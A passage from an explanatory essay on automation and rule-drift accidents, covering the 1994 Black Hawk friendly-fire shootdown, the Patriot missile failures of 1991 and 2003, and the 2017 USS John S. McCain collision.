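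The rules also required the pilots to look at the aircraft. The lead pilot told GAO that he stayed high for as long as he could because he feared ground fire, the terrain and possible enemy aircraft. He then dropped down, looked for three or four seconds and saw no Iraqi flag. The Black Hawks carried extra fuel tanks on small wings, where the Hind, a Russian-built helicopter that Iraq flew, carries weapons. None of the pictures used to train him showed a Black Hawk with those tanks, and the Army had taken its photographs from the ground. He checked the silhouettes in a book he carried and decided he had found two Hinds.

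The lead pilot asked his wingman to confirm. The wingman, who had looked for two or three seconds from further away, answered "Tally two". He later said he meant only that he could see two helicopters, but the lead pilot took it as agreement. The lead pilot told the AWACS that they were engaging, tried Mode I a last time and shot down one helicopter. The wingman shot down the other. He told GAO that they should have taken another pass.

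### Why people had stopped following the rules

The Airspace Control Order required a fighter sweep before any coalition aircraft entered the zone. But the helicopters went to Zakhu so often that they had an official exception, and nobody told the F-15 pilots. Entering before the sweep was reasonable from the helicopter crews' point of view, because they had permission and most trips took them only a few miles past the border. The daily flight schedule did list the Black Hawks, but it said "as required" instead of giving their flying times, because the Army could not predict its helicopter trips as far ahead as the Air Force could plan its patrols.

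The leader of an F-16 squadron had made a special effort to get the helicopters' schedule because his pilots sometimes flew low enough to meet them. His F-15 counterpart did not, because F-15s did not fly low-altitude missions.

Aircraft were supposed to change to a different radio frequency inside the zone, but the Black Hawks stayed on the one they had used on the way in. The F-15s had new jam-resistant radios and the helicopters did not, so even on the same frequency they could not have talked unless the F-15 pilots switched to an ordinary setting. The pilots' orders required this for several other types of aircraft but not for Black Hawks. The task force commander testified that his staff had told him the helicopters stayed on the first frequency as a safety measure. Staying on it kept the crews in contact with a controller, but they could not hear the F-15 pilots describing them as unknown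 aircraft.

AWACS crews had adapted too. One controller handled aircraft on their way to and from the zone, and another took over inside it. But the first controller usually kept control of helicopters throughout, probably because handing them over twice for a short flight across the border seemed wasteful. That day he thought the helicopters were still near the border. The helicopter crew had given their destination by its code name, Lima, and he didn't know it meant Irbil.

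The senior director on the AWACS later said that when the helicopters' symbol no longer matched a live signal, the crew assumed the helicopters had landed and let the symbol disappear. He also did not want to send a false position to commanders on the ground, who were watching the same picture. But the empty space was just as misleading, since anyone who saw it would think no friendly aircraft were there.

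Not all of these practices were workarounds. The early entry had official permission, and the wrong Mode I code was an unintended deviation that nobody corrected. The radio arrangement comes closest to a workaround because it was a deliberate way of coping with incompatible equipment, although the commander knew of it. The controllers adapted the procedure for aeroplanes because there was no written procedure for helicopters, so they had none to work around.

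### Practical drift

Scott Snook, a US Army lieutenant colonel who had himself been a victim of friendly fire, developed his theory of practical drift from this accident. The theory describes the stages by which local practice moves away from the written rules.

The process begins when planners write rules for situations in which everyone's safety depends on what everyone else does. They cannot rehearse every such situation, so they plan for the worst case. In northern Iraq, the rules required fighters to enter the area before other aircraft, aircraft to use a shared radio frequency, and controllers to hand aircraft over to one another formally.

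In daily work, people can usually depart from a rule without causing harm. The helicopters flew low near the border and the fighters flew high, so what one group did seldom affected the other. Following a rule designed to keep them apart therefore took time every day without visibly preventing anything.

So each group fits the rules to its own job. The adjustment works, newcomers learn it as normal practice, and the lack of accidents seems to confirm that it is safe. Before the shootdown, Provide Comfort aircraft had flown more than 50,000 hours over more than 1,000 days without a major accident.

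Eventually something brings the groups back together. Each follows its own local practice but expects the others to follow the written rules, because it has never seen how the others actually work. The flight to Irbil brought the groups together by taking the helicopters into airspace that the fighters were about to search.

Several people made this kind of assumption. The F-15 pilots expected to be first into the zone. The Airborne Command Element heard them call for a visual pass but did not step in, because he didn't think they had committed to an attack and did not expect them to act so fast. The task force commander had ridden in the Black Hawks and thought the AWACS was tracking them well. He also flew F-16s and had seen the helicopters' schedule at F-16 briefings, so he assumed that every squadron received it. The Los Angeles Times' *Elaborate Safety Measures Failed to Avert Disaster*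 (1994) reported that a senior general, asked about a meeting at which the crews should have coordinated their flights, said it was safe to assume "as a matter of routine" that the meeting had taken place.

Drift can therefore be hard to notice from inside. The engineers in Vaughan's study of Challenger came to accept seal damage that they could see. A Black Hawk crew had no view of the F-15 pilots' schedule, and an ordinary trip to Zakhu would not have shown them what was missing from it.

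### Rival explanations

The Air Force gave two accounts that differ in emphasis. The accident board's president described a chain of events from unclear task force guidance to the pilots' mistakes. A separate Air Force task force of more than 120 people reported in September 1994 that two failures by individual crews had contributed: the AWACS crew did not give an accurate picture, and the F-15 pilots misidentified their target. It concluded that the shootdown did not indicate a larger problem in the Air Force. Yet it recommended retraining and recertifying every AWACS crew, which is a strange remedy if the failure was limited to one crew.

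GAO's evidence about the F-15 pilots is harder to explain with Snook's theory. The Airspace Control Order told pilots to report any intercept of an unidentified aircraft to the officer known as the Airborne Command Element. About a week before the shootdown, other F-15 pilots had at first ignored that officer's order to break off an intercept. The director of operations then told the F-15 detachment's representative that the officer's word was final. Officials said the whole fighter community knew about this. If so, superiors had restated the rule too recently for the pilots who fired to have slowly lost touch with it.

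Officials also described an intense rivalry between F-15 and F-16 pilots, who had made the operation's only fighter shootdown. Two F-16s were due in the zone 10 to 15 minutes after the F-15s. The task force commander thought this had contributed to the F-15 pilots' haste, because they would have lost their chance at a shootdown if they had involved the chain of command. There was no military need to hurry. According to the mission director, the fighters could have left to refuel and still caught the helicopters before they crossed the 36th parallel.

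Several of these officials were under investigation themselves and had reason to stress the pilots' indiscipline, so their statements call for some caution. The accident board's legal adviser said that contacting the Airborne Command Element "may not have been common practice", which suggests drift after all. The pilots' accounts do not settle the matter, because the pilots faced possible criminal charges, their stories changed, and the lead pilot had forgotten to switch on his cockpit recording.

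Another explanation is that some aircrews were poorly trained and never properly learned the rules, rather than drifting away from them. Eflein's *A Case Study of Rules of Engagement in Joint Operations* opens with a 1993 statement by the Air Force Secretary that missions supporting UN peacekeeping needed no special training programmes because briefings were enough. The accident board found that some aircrews had an over-simplified understanding of the rules on when they could fire.

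Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, treats the accident as a failure of control. She starts with a safety constraint, here that nobody fires on friendly aircraft, and works up from the equipment and pilots to the senior commanders. At each level she examines what people did to enforce the constraint, what they believed, and what feedback could have corrected them. For example, when the operation changed in September 1991, a reorganisation abolished the post that coordinated the Army helicopters with the air staff, and nothing replaced it. The commander then relied on informal impressions from his own flights instead of systematic checks on what crews were doing.

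Leveson and colleagues accept that practice had moved away from procedure, but they dispute parts of Snook's account. He attributes the missed handover to a broken computer terminal that interfered with communication between the two controllers. They reply that controllers normally did not hand over helicopters, even when they sat side by side.

A counterfactual test checks whether the outcome would have changed if one thing had been different. *Two Causal Analyses of the Black Hawk Shootdown during Operation Provide Comfort* (Ladkin and Stuphorn, 2004) compares Snook's analysis with one that uses Why-Because Analysis, a method built around this test. Several of the best-known departures from the rules look less important by this test. Even on the right frequency, the helicopters could not have talked to the F-15s. Even if the helicopters had used the right Mode I code, the F-15s might have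 displayed nothing, because they apparently failed to display replies that should have appeared with any code. A proper handover looks more important, because the controller responsible for the zone would have known about the helicopters when the F-15 pilots reported unknown contacts.

Drift therefore explains a good deal about why the F-15 pilots and the controllers knew so little about who was in the zone. It explains less about why the pilots fired after one brief look each. It does not explain the incompatible radios or the missing helicopter procedures, because there was no sound arrangement to drift away from. Leveson's account explains those better, but it identifies so many failures that it gives little idea of which mattered most. GAO declined to predict whether a call to the Airborne Command Element would have saved the helicopters.

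The military investigated 14 officers and court-martialled one, the AWACS senior director, who was acquitted. Both fighter pilots received letters of reprimand, and in 1995 the Air Force barred them from flying duties for three years. Commanders started changing the operation the day after the shootdown. They put the helicopters' flight times on the daily schedule, gave them radios that could reach the fighters, and painted white stripes on their rotor blades. They also required every aircraft to confirm by voice, before entering the zone, that its Mode IV had passed a check. Like the test of the takeoff warning after the Detroit crash, this check can catch a fault before a fighter pilot has to interpret a missing Mode IV reply.

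## The Patriot air-defence system in 1991 and 2003

The F-15 pilots over northern Iraq identified their targets by eye and fired by hand. The US Army's Patriot, a mobile system for shooting down aircraft and missiles, can do both automatically. In February 1991 a Patriot battery did not fire at an Iraqi missile, which then killed 28 American soldiers. A simple workaround would probably have kept the battery tracking properly, but nobody told the crew how often to use it. In 2003 Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three aircrew. Commanders had adopted a workaround as a precaution before the second aircraft was lost, but it failed to prevent the loss.

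### What Patriot automates

In 1991 a Patriot battery had one radar, a control station and eight launchers, and a battalion command centre directed about six batteries. Software in the control station joins successive radar returns into a track and classifies it by its flight path and other features, for example as an aircraft or a ballistic missile. According to MIT Technology Review, the computers also predict where a missile will land and display their conclusions as icons. The two soldiers in the station therefore first see an icon that already classifies the track, though they can call up its speed and other data. They can also send an identification friend or foe (IFF) query.

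The operators' next decision depends on the battery's mode. Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s, describes two modes in *Patriot Wars*. In semi-automatic mode, the computer helps prepare an engagement but launches nothing until an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it launches unless an operator stops it, so the battery will fire if the crew hesitates. Operators can also abort a missile in flight.

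A contractor's engineer told Hawley that the automatic mode's logic came from Safeguard, a 1970s American system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where there is more traffic and a greater chance of confusing one object with another. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode.

In the 1991 Gulf War, Patriot crews switched to automatic mode against Iraqi Scud ballistic missiles. Hawley considers such engagements too fast and complex for an operator to control each step. MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) course slides give a flight time of three to four minutes for another Iraqi missile, the Al Samoud. The Army came out of the war confident in automatic mode. In a 1992 paper, Hawley warned against relying on it, but he could not persuade the officials who developed the system and its training.

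### Dhahran: a third of a second

On 25 February 1991 a Scud hit an Army barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. Alpha Battery, which was protecting the air base there, never engaged the missile. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traces the failure to how the battery's computer handled time.

After the radar picked up something that looked like a Scud, the software used the object's speed and the time of the last detection to predict where it would be next. It then processed only the radar returns from a small region around that point, called the range gate. The software treated an object inside the gate as a confirmed Scud. If the gate was in the wrong place, the software discarded the Scud's return along with everything else outside the gate.

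The clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers, so the software multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. In binary, 0.1 has endless digits (0.000110011...), just as one third does in decimal. The computer's registers held only 24 bits, so the software had to cut the number off. Skeel, in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, gives the stored value as

0.1 × (1 − 2⁻²⁰),

which is too small by about one part in a million. Each tick of the clock therefore lost about 0.000000095 seconds. Alpha Battery had been running for about 100 hours, or 3.6 million ticks, so the total was

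3,600,000 × 0.1 × 2⁻²⁰ = 360,000 / 1,048,576 ≈ 0.3433 seconds.

GAO reports the same timing error and a range-gate error of 687 metres, which together imply a missile speed of about 2,000 metres a second. But GAO also gives a Scud's speed as about Mach 5, or 3,750 miles an hour (1,676 metres a second), and at that speed the range-gate error would be about 575 metres. The difference does not affect the explanation, because the Scud would have been well outside the gate at either speed.

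The last column below extends a measurement from Israeli batteries, a 20% shift after eight hours, in proportion to running time.

| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Error GAO reports (metres) | Shift of range gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 | 20% |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 | 50% |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 | 120% |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 | 180% |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 | 250% |

Army officials told GAO that the system could not track a Scud once the shift reached 50%. By that measure, Alpha Battery had been unable to track one for about 80 hours.

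Skeel, a computer scientist, realised that the rounding error alone could not explain this. Tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses, which the software finds by subtracting one pulse's time from the other's. If both times are a third of a second too low, the error cancels out. He found that programmers had added a more accurate time conversion to help Patriot cope with fast missiles, but had not put it in all of the half a dozen or so places that needed it. The software was therefore subtracting a time with the error from a time without it, so the previously harmless error no longer cancelled out.

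The error had not mattered in Patriot's intended role, which was to defend Europe against Soviet aircraft, moving often and running for only a few hours in each place. In the Gulf, batteries stayed in place to guard airfields, ports and cities. The Israelis attached data recorders to theirs, but US commanders did not, because they feared the recorders might shut the system down.

The Israeli measurement reached the Patriot Project Office in Alabama on 11 February. Officials thought it was atypical because they assumed that other crews did not run their systems for eight hours at a time. They corrected the software and released the new version on 16 February, but they did not work out how long a battery could run before it stopped tracking Scuds. Simple proportion would have given them 20 hours.

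On 21 February the office warned users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate, and said a software change was on its way. It did not specify how many hours counted as very long. Officials told GAO they had presumed no one would run a battery long enough for it to lose a target, so they saw no need for more detail.

Switching the computer off and on would have reset the clock to zero, and took 60 to 90 seconds. A crew that did this every eight hours would have lost less than five minutes of cover a day. Unlike pulling the breakers on AirAsia 8501, this reset would have restored a protection, and the interruption was short and predictable. The crew only needed to know that the reset was necessary and how often to do it. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. The Army blamed the delay on the difficulty of arranging transport in wartime.

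With a correct clock, Alpha Battery would have had a chance to fire, but it might still have missed. According to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, GAO later found that Patriots had intercepted no more than four of 47 Scuds in the 1991 war.

### The British Tornado

By 2003 Patriot was better at hitting missiles, but friendly aircraft far outnumbered enemy missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, counted nine Iraqi ballistic missiles aimed at areas that Patriots were defending, and about 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft. If the software had misclassified just one flight in 4,500 as a missile, there would have been about as many false missiles as real ones. The Board judged that Patriots had stopped eight of the nine missiles and probably the ninth. But US batteries made only 11 engagements in all, nine against missiles and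 two against friendly aircraft.

The first was a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait at 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March. As it began its descent, a Patriot crew's screen showed it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmissions, heading straight for them. The crew sent an IFF query and got no reply. Their missile hit the Tornado at about 18,000 feet and killed the pilot and navigator, according to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004).

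The classification mattered because Patriot units had no assigned role against aircraft in this war, but they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles. The software's criteria covered such missiles from around the world and were so broad that a descending Tornado met them. The RAF board of inquiry thought the Army should have narrowed the criteria to the known threat from Iraq. According to a 2004 Times report in the AI Incident Database, nobody fired an anti-radiation weapon at coalition ground systems during the war.

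The missing IFF reply also contributed to the classification. The ground crew had tested the Tornado's encrypted Mode 4 before the flight, and the navigator had checked the switches, but the board found no firm evidence that the aircraft had answered any query during the mission. It thought a power failure was the most likely cause. Some power failures produced no warning in the cockpit, as happened when the takeoff warning system lost power at Detroit. There were procedures for returning without IFF, but the crew could use them only if they knew their IFF had failed.

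The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it reached its battalion through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery and had no access to the wider air picture. The poor communications may be why it had not loaded the codes for the unencrypted Mode 1, which all coalition aircraft used. The board thought the missing codes made the accident more likely, but that is true only if the fault had left the Tornado able to answer in Mode 1. A complete loss of power would have prevented it from answering.

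Accounts differ on how long the crew had to decide. The RAF board says they had about a minute, and that the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed if they had waited. Hawley has put the decision time at under ten seconds. Accounts also differ on whether the crew or the system fired. The slides from MIT OpenCourseWare describe both 2003 shootdowns as believed to be automatic. The board, which had the crew's witness statements, says the crew launched the missile, and its version is better supported. If the board is right, a rule requiring a person's consent would not have saved the Tornado, because the crew believed the symbol and consented to the launch.

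US Central Command, which ran the war, found that the Patriot crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Central Command officials attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's transponder. The British board agreed about the transponder and the crew's compliance, but named seven other contributing factors, five of which concerned Patriot's software, rules, training and operation.

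### The F/A-18 and the launchers on standby

After the Tornado shootdown, according to Hawley, Patriot units began keeping their launchers on standby. A battery could stay in automatic mode, but it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. Commanders apparently wanted to check each target again before firing. Semi-automatic mode would have let them do so, but without the automation they thought they needed against ballistic missiles. So they used the launcher setting to add a pause to automatic mode.

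Just after midnight on 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying a US Navy F/A-18 back to its aircraft carrier from central Iraq. A Patriot battery reported a ballistic missile to its battalion command centre. Seconds later, a second battery nearer the front also reported one and concluded that the missile was heading towards the battery. The matching reports left everyone "increasingly confident" that the missile was real, according to Central Command's summary, quoted in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). Hawley attributes the missile track to electromagnetic interference with the radar. If the same interference affected both batteries, the second report added very little evidence.

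The battalion's tactical director then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley says the director meant only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, and the director either did not know this or forgot it under pressure. With a hostile track on the screen, the first launcher to become ready fired, and White was killed.

Three accounts support this sequence. Hawley's is the most detailed, and he led the Army laboratory's later review of the shootdowns. Central Command's summary, as quoted by NBC News, says that the centre ordered the battery "to launch status", that two missiles followed, and that the way the soldiers obtained launch status violated procedure. *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004), which draws on unnamed sources, also says that an order to bring the launchers up set off an automatic launch. Riggs was a Dallas television reporter who had spent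 the early part of the war with the battalion. The Washington Post says that the centre ordered the launch, rather than launch status, but that looks like a paraphrase of the summary.

It is less certain that the loss of the Tornado prompted the precaution. In Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011), Hawley himself wrote that standby became standard practice in some units after the shootdowns, plural. But if someone had to order the launchers to ready on 2 April, they cannot have been ready already. There is strong evidence that the pause failed because automatic firing was still selected, and somewhat weaker evidence that commanders had introduced the pause in the ten days since the first loss.

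The arrangement was weak because the order to make a launcher ready had different effects in different modes. In semi-automatic mode, a ready launcher still waits for an operator before firing. In automatic mode, only standby prevented a launch, so making the launcher ready amounted to firing the missile. The person giving the order was in the command centre, but the mode setting was at the battery.

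Investigators also disagree about what the batteries had detected. Central Command says the batteries mistook the aircraft itself for a missile. Hawley wrote the same in 2007, but a decade later he described a false track with no object behind it. The interceptor carries its own radar and destroys its target by hitting it. In his later account, it flew to where the missile should have been and detected White's aircraft nearby.

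### Crews who held fire

The soldiers had seen false missile tracks before. Riggs's team was in the battalion's operations centre in Kuwait before the invasion when an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, burst in shouting "Don't shoot!" Soldiers said afterwards that they had nearly shot down a Navy F/A-18. One officer was writing daily reports about the false tracks for higher command. A leaked Army review found that a battery in Jordan had seen the same problem, and that nobody had told the units supporting the Marines in Kuwait. Raytheon's instructor could not reproduce the false tracks, so crews could not practise recognising them.

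White's father told Riggs that the pilots' only warning had been the news of the Tornado. In an email shortly before his death, White mentioned "steering clear of the Patriot batteries". Other pilots also had reason to be nervous about the Patriots. On 24 March, a US F-16 pilot who believed a Patriot radar had targeted the aircraft fired on the radar and damaged it. No one was hurt.

Riggs's sources also describe two occasions when crews prevented further losses. On the night White died, officers at another battery about 100 miles south saw the symbol for the second F/A-18 in his flight change from "unknown" to "ballistic missile". Despite orders to launch, they waited to examine the flight data, and the aircraft survived. They had more time than the battery near Karbala because they were further from the supposed missile's target. The next day, the display at the battery that had fired at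 White showed 15 missiles at once, and the battery lost contact with the command centre. Its officers had authority to shoot in those circumstances, but they no longer trusted the display and held fire.

The first was a deviation from an order, and the second was a use of discretion. Both depended on people treating the symbol as something to verify. Both actions would have been serious mistakes if the missiles had been real, and the crews could not be certain that they weren't.

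None of the battalion's data recorders was working that night, which made the shootdown nearly impossible to reconstruct accurately. Central Command said no discipline was warranted, but an Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley considers the recommendation hindsight bias, since the crew had no reason at the time to think they had fired at an aircraft.

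### "Undisciplined automation"

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre at Fort Bliss, Texas, asked how crews could be vigilant at the right moment. He described their work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". He wanted an explanation of how the Army had reached a point where the shootdowns were almost inevitable, not another reconstruction of them. Hawley's team spent that summer and autumn reading the inquiries, interviewing staff and watching crews train.

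*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) summarises the findings. (MANPRINT is the Army's programme for fitting equipment to its users.) The team traced the problem first to "undisciplined automation" by developers, the team's term for what Parasuraman and Riley call abuse of automation. Nobody had worked out which tasks were left for the crew, whether people could do them, or how to train for them. Tests before the war had shown that the software sometimes misclassified tracks, but crews' training and procedures did not cover this.

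The second finding was that crews misused the system, specifically through automation bias, but the team did not put most of the blame on the crews. They worked in a culture that encouraged them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system "without question". The Army's own board criticised training built on "rote drills" and said that Patriot was too lethal for crews with such limited training. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions. According to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army had already conceded in a briefing that control officers spent 12 years training mainly for ballistic missiles, while some of the skills they needed to track other traffic "atrophied".

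Hawley doubts that more effort from the crews would have been enough. Like Bainbridge, he thinks people are poor at monitoring for long periods, and he calls it unreasonable to expect them to supervise a system as complex as Patriot reliably. In his view, a poorly trained crew makes an automated system fully automatic in practice, whatever the official policy on human control.

Hawley had been warning the Army about this since 1992, so he had a professional stake in being right, but the other inquiries support much of what he says. The RAF board described the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado as fully trained. This is consistent with Hawley's complaint, which is about the training standard rather than whether the crew met it. Their training taught them to recognise generic threats, but not false alarms or the threats specific to Iraq.

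The Defense Science Board put more weight on equipment. It found that Mode 4 of the IFF system had performed "very poorly", as it had in many exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. It also found that the links between Patriot and other air-defence systems were so weak that a battery could be "very much alone". Its third criticism, close to Hawley's, was that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack, which was not what the crews faced in Iraq. The board recommended giving operators more control.

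These explanations do not fit both losses equally well. A working transponder would have saved the Tornado, as the British board concluded. It would probably not have saved White if Hawley's later account is right and the software was following a false track. Better communications might have helped the Tornado, but in White's case the batteries and the command centre were in contact and reinforced each other's mistake. Overtrust appears in both cases, so Hawley's account covers more of the evidence, although it explains less about why the software was wrong.

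### What changed afterwards

Immediately after the second shootdown, the US Air Force, which had operational control of Patriot units, forbade them to fire without its specific authority, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for a crew to ask permission, so the order effectively took Patriot out of the war. Fortunately, there were no more missiles for it to stop.

Over the following years the Army gave crews a better way to get their second look than using standby. It added a control called Weapon Safe, which requires an operator to consent to each engagement. The Army also increased oversight of firing decisions, trained crews on incidents like those of 2003, and began teaching them to question the system's classifications. Hawley thought the most important change was that the Army accepted that the system could be wrong. The head of RAF Strike Command recommended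 an IFF check with a controller after every takeoff and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure.

Training proved harder to change. In a 2006 test of new Patriot software, friendly-fire incidents and the conditions that lead to them were still "all-too-frequent". The test unit had completed its training events without reaching the required performance. Hawley writes that planners restricted or scripted parts of the test to work around the crews' weaknesses, which made the test a poor guide to how the system would perform in war.

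Part of the difficulty was that when a test exposed poor training, the evaluators could tell the responsible commands but could not require a plan for fixing it. The programme manager did have to produce such a plan for any equipment fault a test exposed. Hawley also blames the Pentagon's habit of settling detailed requirements at the start and testing with users near the end, when changes are expensive. The same problem is central to Jeffrey Ding's theory of software acquisition.

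His team built a demonstration course around repeated practice on hard cases, and it went well. By 2011, he wrote in Armed Forces Journal, units could get the extra training equipment, but the Army had done little to adopt the method. In 2017 he judged that training was still not substantially longer and that soldiers still moved on before they became proficient. Incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in tests, especially when events did not go as planned, and the Air Force still had the final say over any Patriot launch.

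## The USS John S. McCain collision in 2017

The captain of the US Navy destroyer John S. McCain distrusted its automated steering system, so he used a backup mode with less automation, whereas the commanders who put Patriot launchers on standby had kept the automation and added a pause. He did not realise that the backup mode lacked a safeguard. Before dawn on 21 August 2017, as the ship entered the Singapore Strait, its crew lost track of which console controlled the rudder, and the destroyer turned into the path of the oil tanker Alnic MC. The collision killed ten sailors and injured 48.

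### How control passes between stations

Northrop Grumman's Integrated Bridge and Navigation System (IBNS) linked the ship's steering, throttles, radar and digital charts through a network of touch-screen consoles. The helmsman still had a wheel, but set the ship's speed on the screen. Miller, Rose and colleagues reported in a 2019 ProPublica investigation of the collision that the Navy wanted as few as three sailors to run a bridge that could hold a dozen or more. The first destroyer sailed with the system in 2011, and the McCain received it in 2016.

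Sailors could steer the *McCain* from five places, according to *Collision Between Alnic MC and the USS John S McCain* (2018), the official investigation report by Singapore's Transport Safety Investigation Bureau. Four were on the bridge, including the helm and the lee helm next to it. The fifth, aft steering, was towards the stern and mainly for emergencies. The helmsman usually controlled both steering and speed, but in difficult waters a second sailor could take over speed at the lee helm.

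The system had an automatic setting and two manual modes. Computer-assisted mode sent the helmsman's orders through the steering computer, while backup manual mode sent them through analogue circuits.

The modes also had different rules for transferring control. In computer-assisted mode, a sailor at each station had to press a button before steering moved from one to the other. In backup manual, a sailor at any station could take the steering without the consent of the sailor who had it. The designers allowed this so that sailors elsewhere could steer at once if an attack destroyed the bridge. But it also meant that a wrong selection at the next console could take the steering away from the helmsman. The only sign on his screen would be a change in a small box of green text, slightly larger than ordinary print, that named the station in control.

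The ship had two propeller shafts, and their throttles normally moved together, or were "ganged". Transferring control of the throttles to another station unlinked them, and the sailor who received control had to link them again.

### Why the captain preferred backup manual

The captain, Commander Alfredo Sanchez, had had trouble with the system almost from the start. By March 2017 his engineers were calling it "unstable". In the first three weeks of August it issued 63 alerts, most of them about the steering and most of them false alarms. Sanchez had compared notes with two other captains, and all three thought the automated functions were too complex for crowded waters. "I'm a dinosaur, maybe, but that's why I do it," he told investigators about his use of backup manual. At about 04:35 on the day of the collision, he ordered backup manual within a minute of another false alarm.

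The ship typically ran in backup manual mode, according to Soule's blog summary of the NTSB's analysis. Choosing that mode on a particular night could count as ordinary discretion, since the system offered it. But routinely using an emergency setting because the normal one kept raising false alarms was closer to a workaround.

Sanchez had little chance of learning what he was giving up. The manual on board was three years out of date, and the Navy later admitted that the instructions on the bridge lacked clear procedures for transferring steering and thrust. The crew noticed the false alarms every day, but the missing consent step could matter only during a transfer of control between stations.

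### The last five minutes

The sailor at the helm had steered the ship alone only six times. He had taken over so the previous helmsman could eat. At about 05:19 Sanchez saw him struggling to hold course while adjusting speed, and ordered the throttles moved to the lee helm and steering kept where it was. Nobody had discussed this change at the briefing for the passage, and the helmsman could remember practising it only once or twice.

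The times and courses below come from the Singapore report, Miller and colleagues, and the U.S. Navy's *USS Fitzgerald and USS John S McCain Collision Reports*, published in November 2017.

| Time | Event | Course |
|---|---|---|
| About 05:19 | Captain orders the split | 230° |
| 05:20:39 | Lee helm takes steering; rudder moves to centre | |
| 05:20:47 | Lee helm takes the port (left) throttle | |
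| Just before 05:21 | Helmsman reports loss of steering | 228° |
| About 05:22 | Captain orders 10 knots; only the port shaft slows | 216° |
| About 05:22:45 | Captain orders 5 knots | 204° |
| 05:23:01 | Aft steering takes control | 194° |
| About 05:23:15 | Helm takes it back | |
| 05:23:27 | Aft steering takes it again | 183° |
| About 05:23:40 | Right rudder nearly stops the turn | 177° |
| 05:23:58 | Collision | |

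According to the NTSB report, as quoted by the magazine Professional Mariner, at 05:20:39 steering moved from the helm to the lee helm and the mode changed from backup manual to computer-assisted. The rudder went from 3° right to centre. The helmsman had been holding a little right rudder against the current, so the ship began to drift left. When he turned the wheel and nothing happened, he reported that he had lost steering, as his training required.

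Nobody has established who transferred steering to the lee helm. The three sailors at the consoles all denied touching a control that could have done it, but the system's logs show no malfunction. Miller and colleagues describe the transfer of the port throttle before they mention the helmsman's report, whereas in the Navy's timeline the lee helm took steering eight seconds before it took the throttle. The Navy's sequence would fit someone selecting steering by mistake when they meant to transfer the throttles.

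The supervisor transferring the throttles had to do it one at a time. He had transferred the port throttle when the helmsman called out, and he stopped to announce the emergency over the ship's intercom. Someone transferred the starboard (right) throttle later. The lee helmsman remembered ticking the box that linked the two, but investigators found they were still separate. So when the captain ordered the ship to slow down, the lee helmsman slowed only the port shaft. The starboard shaft stayed at the 20-knot setting for another 68 seconds, which pushed the ship further left.

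The recorded courses show roughly how much each mistake mattered. The ship turned about 14° in the 80 seconds between the steering transfer and the order to slow down, and about 39° in the next 100 seconds. Confusion over the steering started the turn, but most of it came after the shafts were turning at different speeds.

The officers on the bridge could see that the rudder was centred and the ship was still turning. They concentrated on the steering, which had produced many alerts before, and ordered aft steering to take over. A sailor there pressed a red override button, which gives control to the station where it is pressed. Many of the crew believed that it sent control to the stern, so a sailor on the bridge pressed the button there to help, and took control back from aft steering. When aft steering regained control, the rudder order at its console was 33° left, which made the ship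 turn faster. The Navy says the sailor there had failed to check the order, while the Singapore investigators trace it to a test of the steering.

The Alnic's master had seen the destroyer closing on his bow but assumed that a warship was fast enough to pass ahead. He slowed his engine only moments before the impact. Neither ship sounded a warning. The tanker's bow tore a 28-foot hole in the destroyer's side, and the sleeping compartment where the ten sailors died flooded in less than a minute.

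Requiring the helmsman's consent would probably have broken this sequence. Without a report of lost steering, nobody would have interrupted the transfer or ordered a sudden reduction in speed, although the throttles would still have separated. But an inexperienced helmsman who was expecting to hand over a control might have accepted the wrong request.

### Crew, procedures and design

In its November 2017 report, the Navy blamed the collision mainly on the captain and crew. The ship never physically lost steering, and no senior officer questioned the helmsman's report. The Navy also faulted Sanchez for rejecting advice to bring in the sea and anchor detail, a larger team with specially qualified helmsmen, before the ship entered the strait. It thought a collision would have been unlikely with that team on duty. Sanchez had wanted his sailors to get another hour's sleep. Two months earlier,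 the destroyer USS Fitzgerald had collided with a cargo ship, killing seven, and he had heard that some of the Fitzgerald's crew had been working 100-hour weeks.

The criticism of Sanchez is reasonable, since a practised helmsman might have needed no help with the throttles. But the NTSB asked why the sailors on watch were so poorly prepared. The summary of its 2019 report, *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC*, gives the probable cause as the Navy's lack of effective oversight, which led to insufficient training and inadequate bridge procedures. It lists three contributing factors: backup manual mode, the bridge team's loss of awareness, and the team's failure to follow the emergency procedure, which included warning nearby ships.

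Sailors at every level had little training on the system. The chief petty officer responsible for teaching it had received at most an hour of instruction. The lee helmsman and his supervisor had come from a cruiser with different controls, and the chief had cleared them for duty without proper training. Soule notes that sailors could qualify without showing that they could transfer control between stations.

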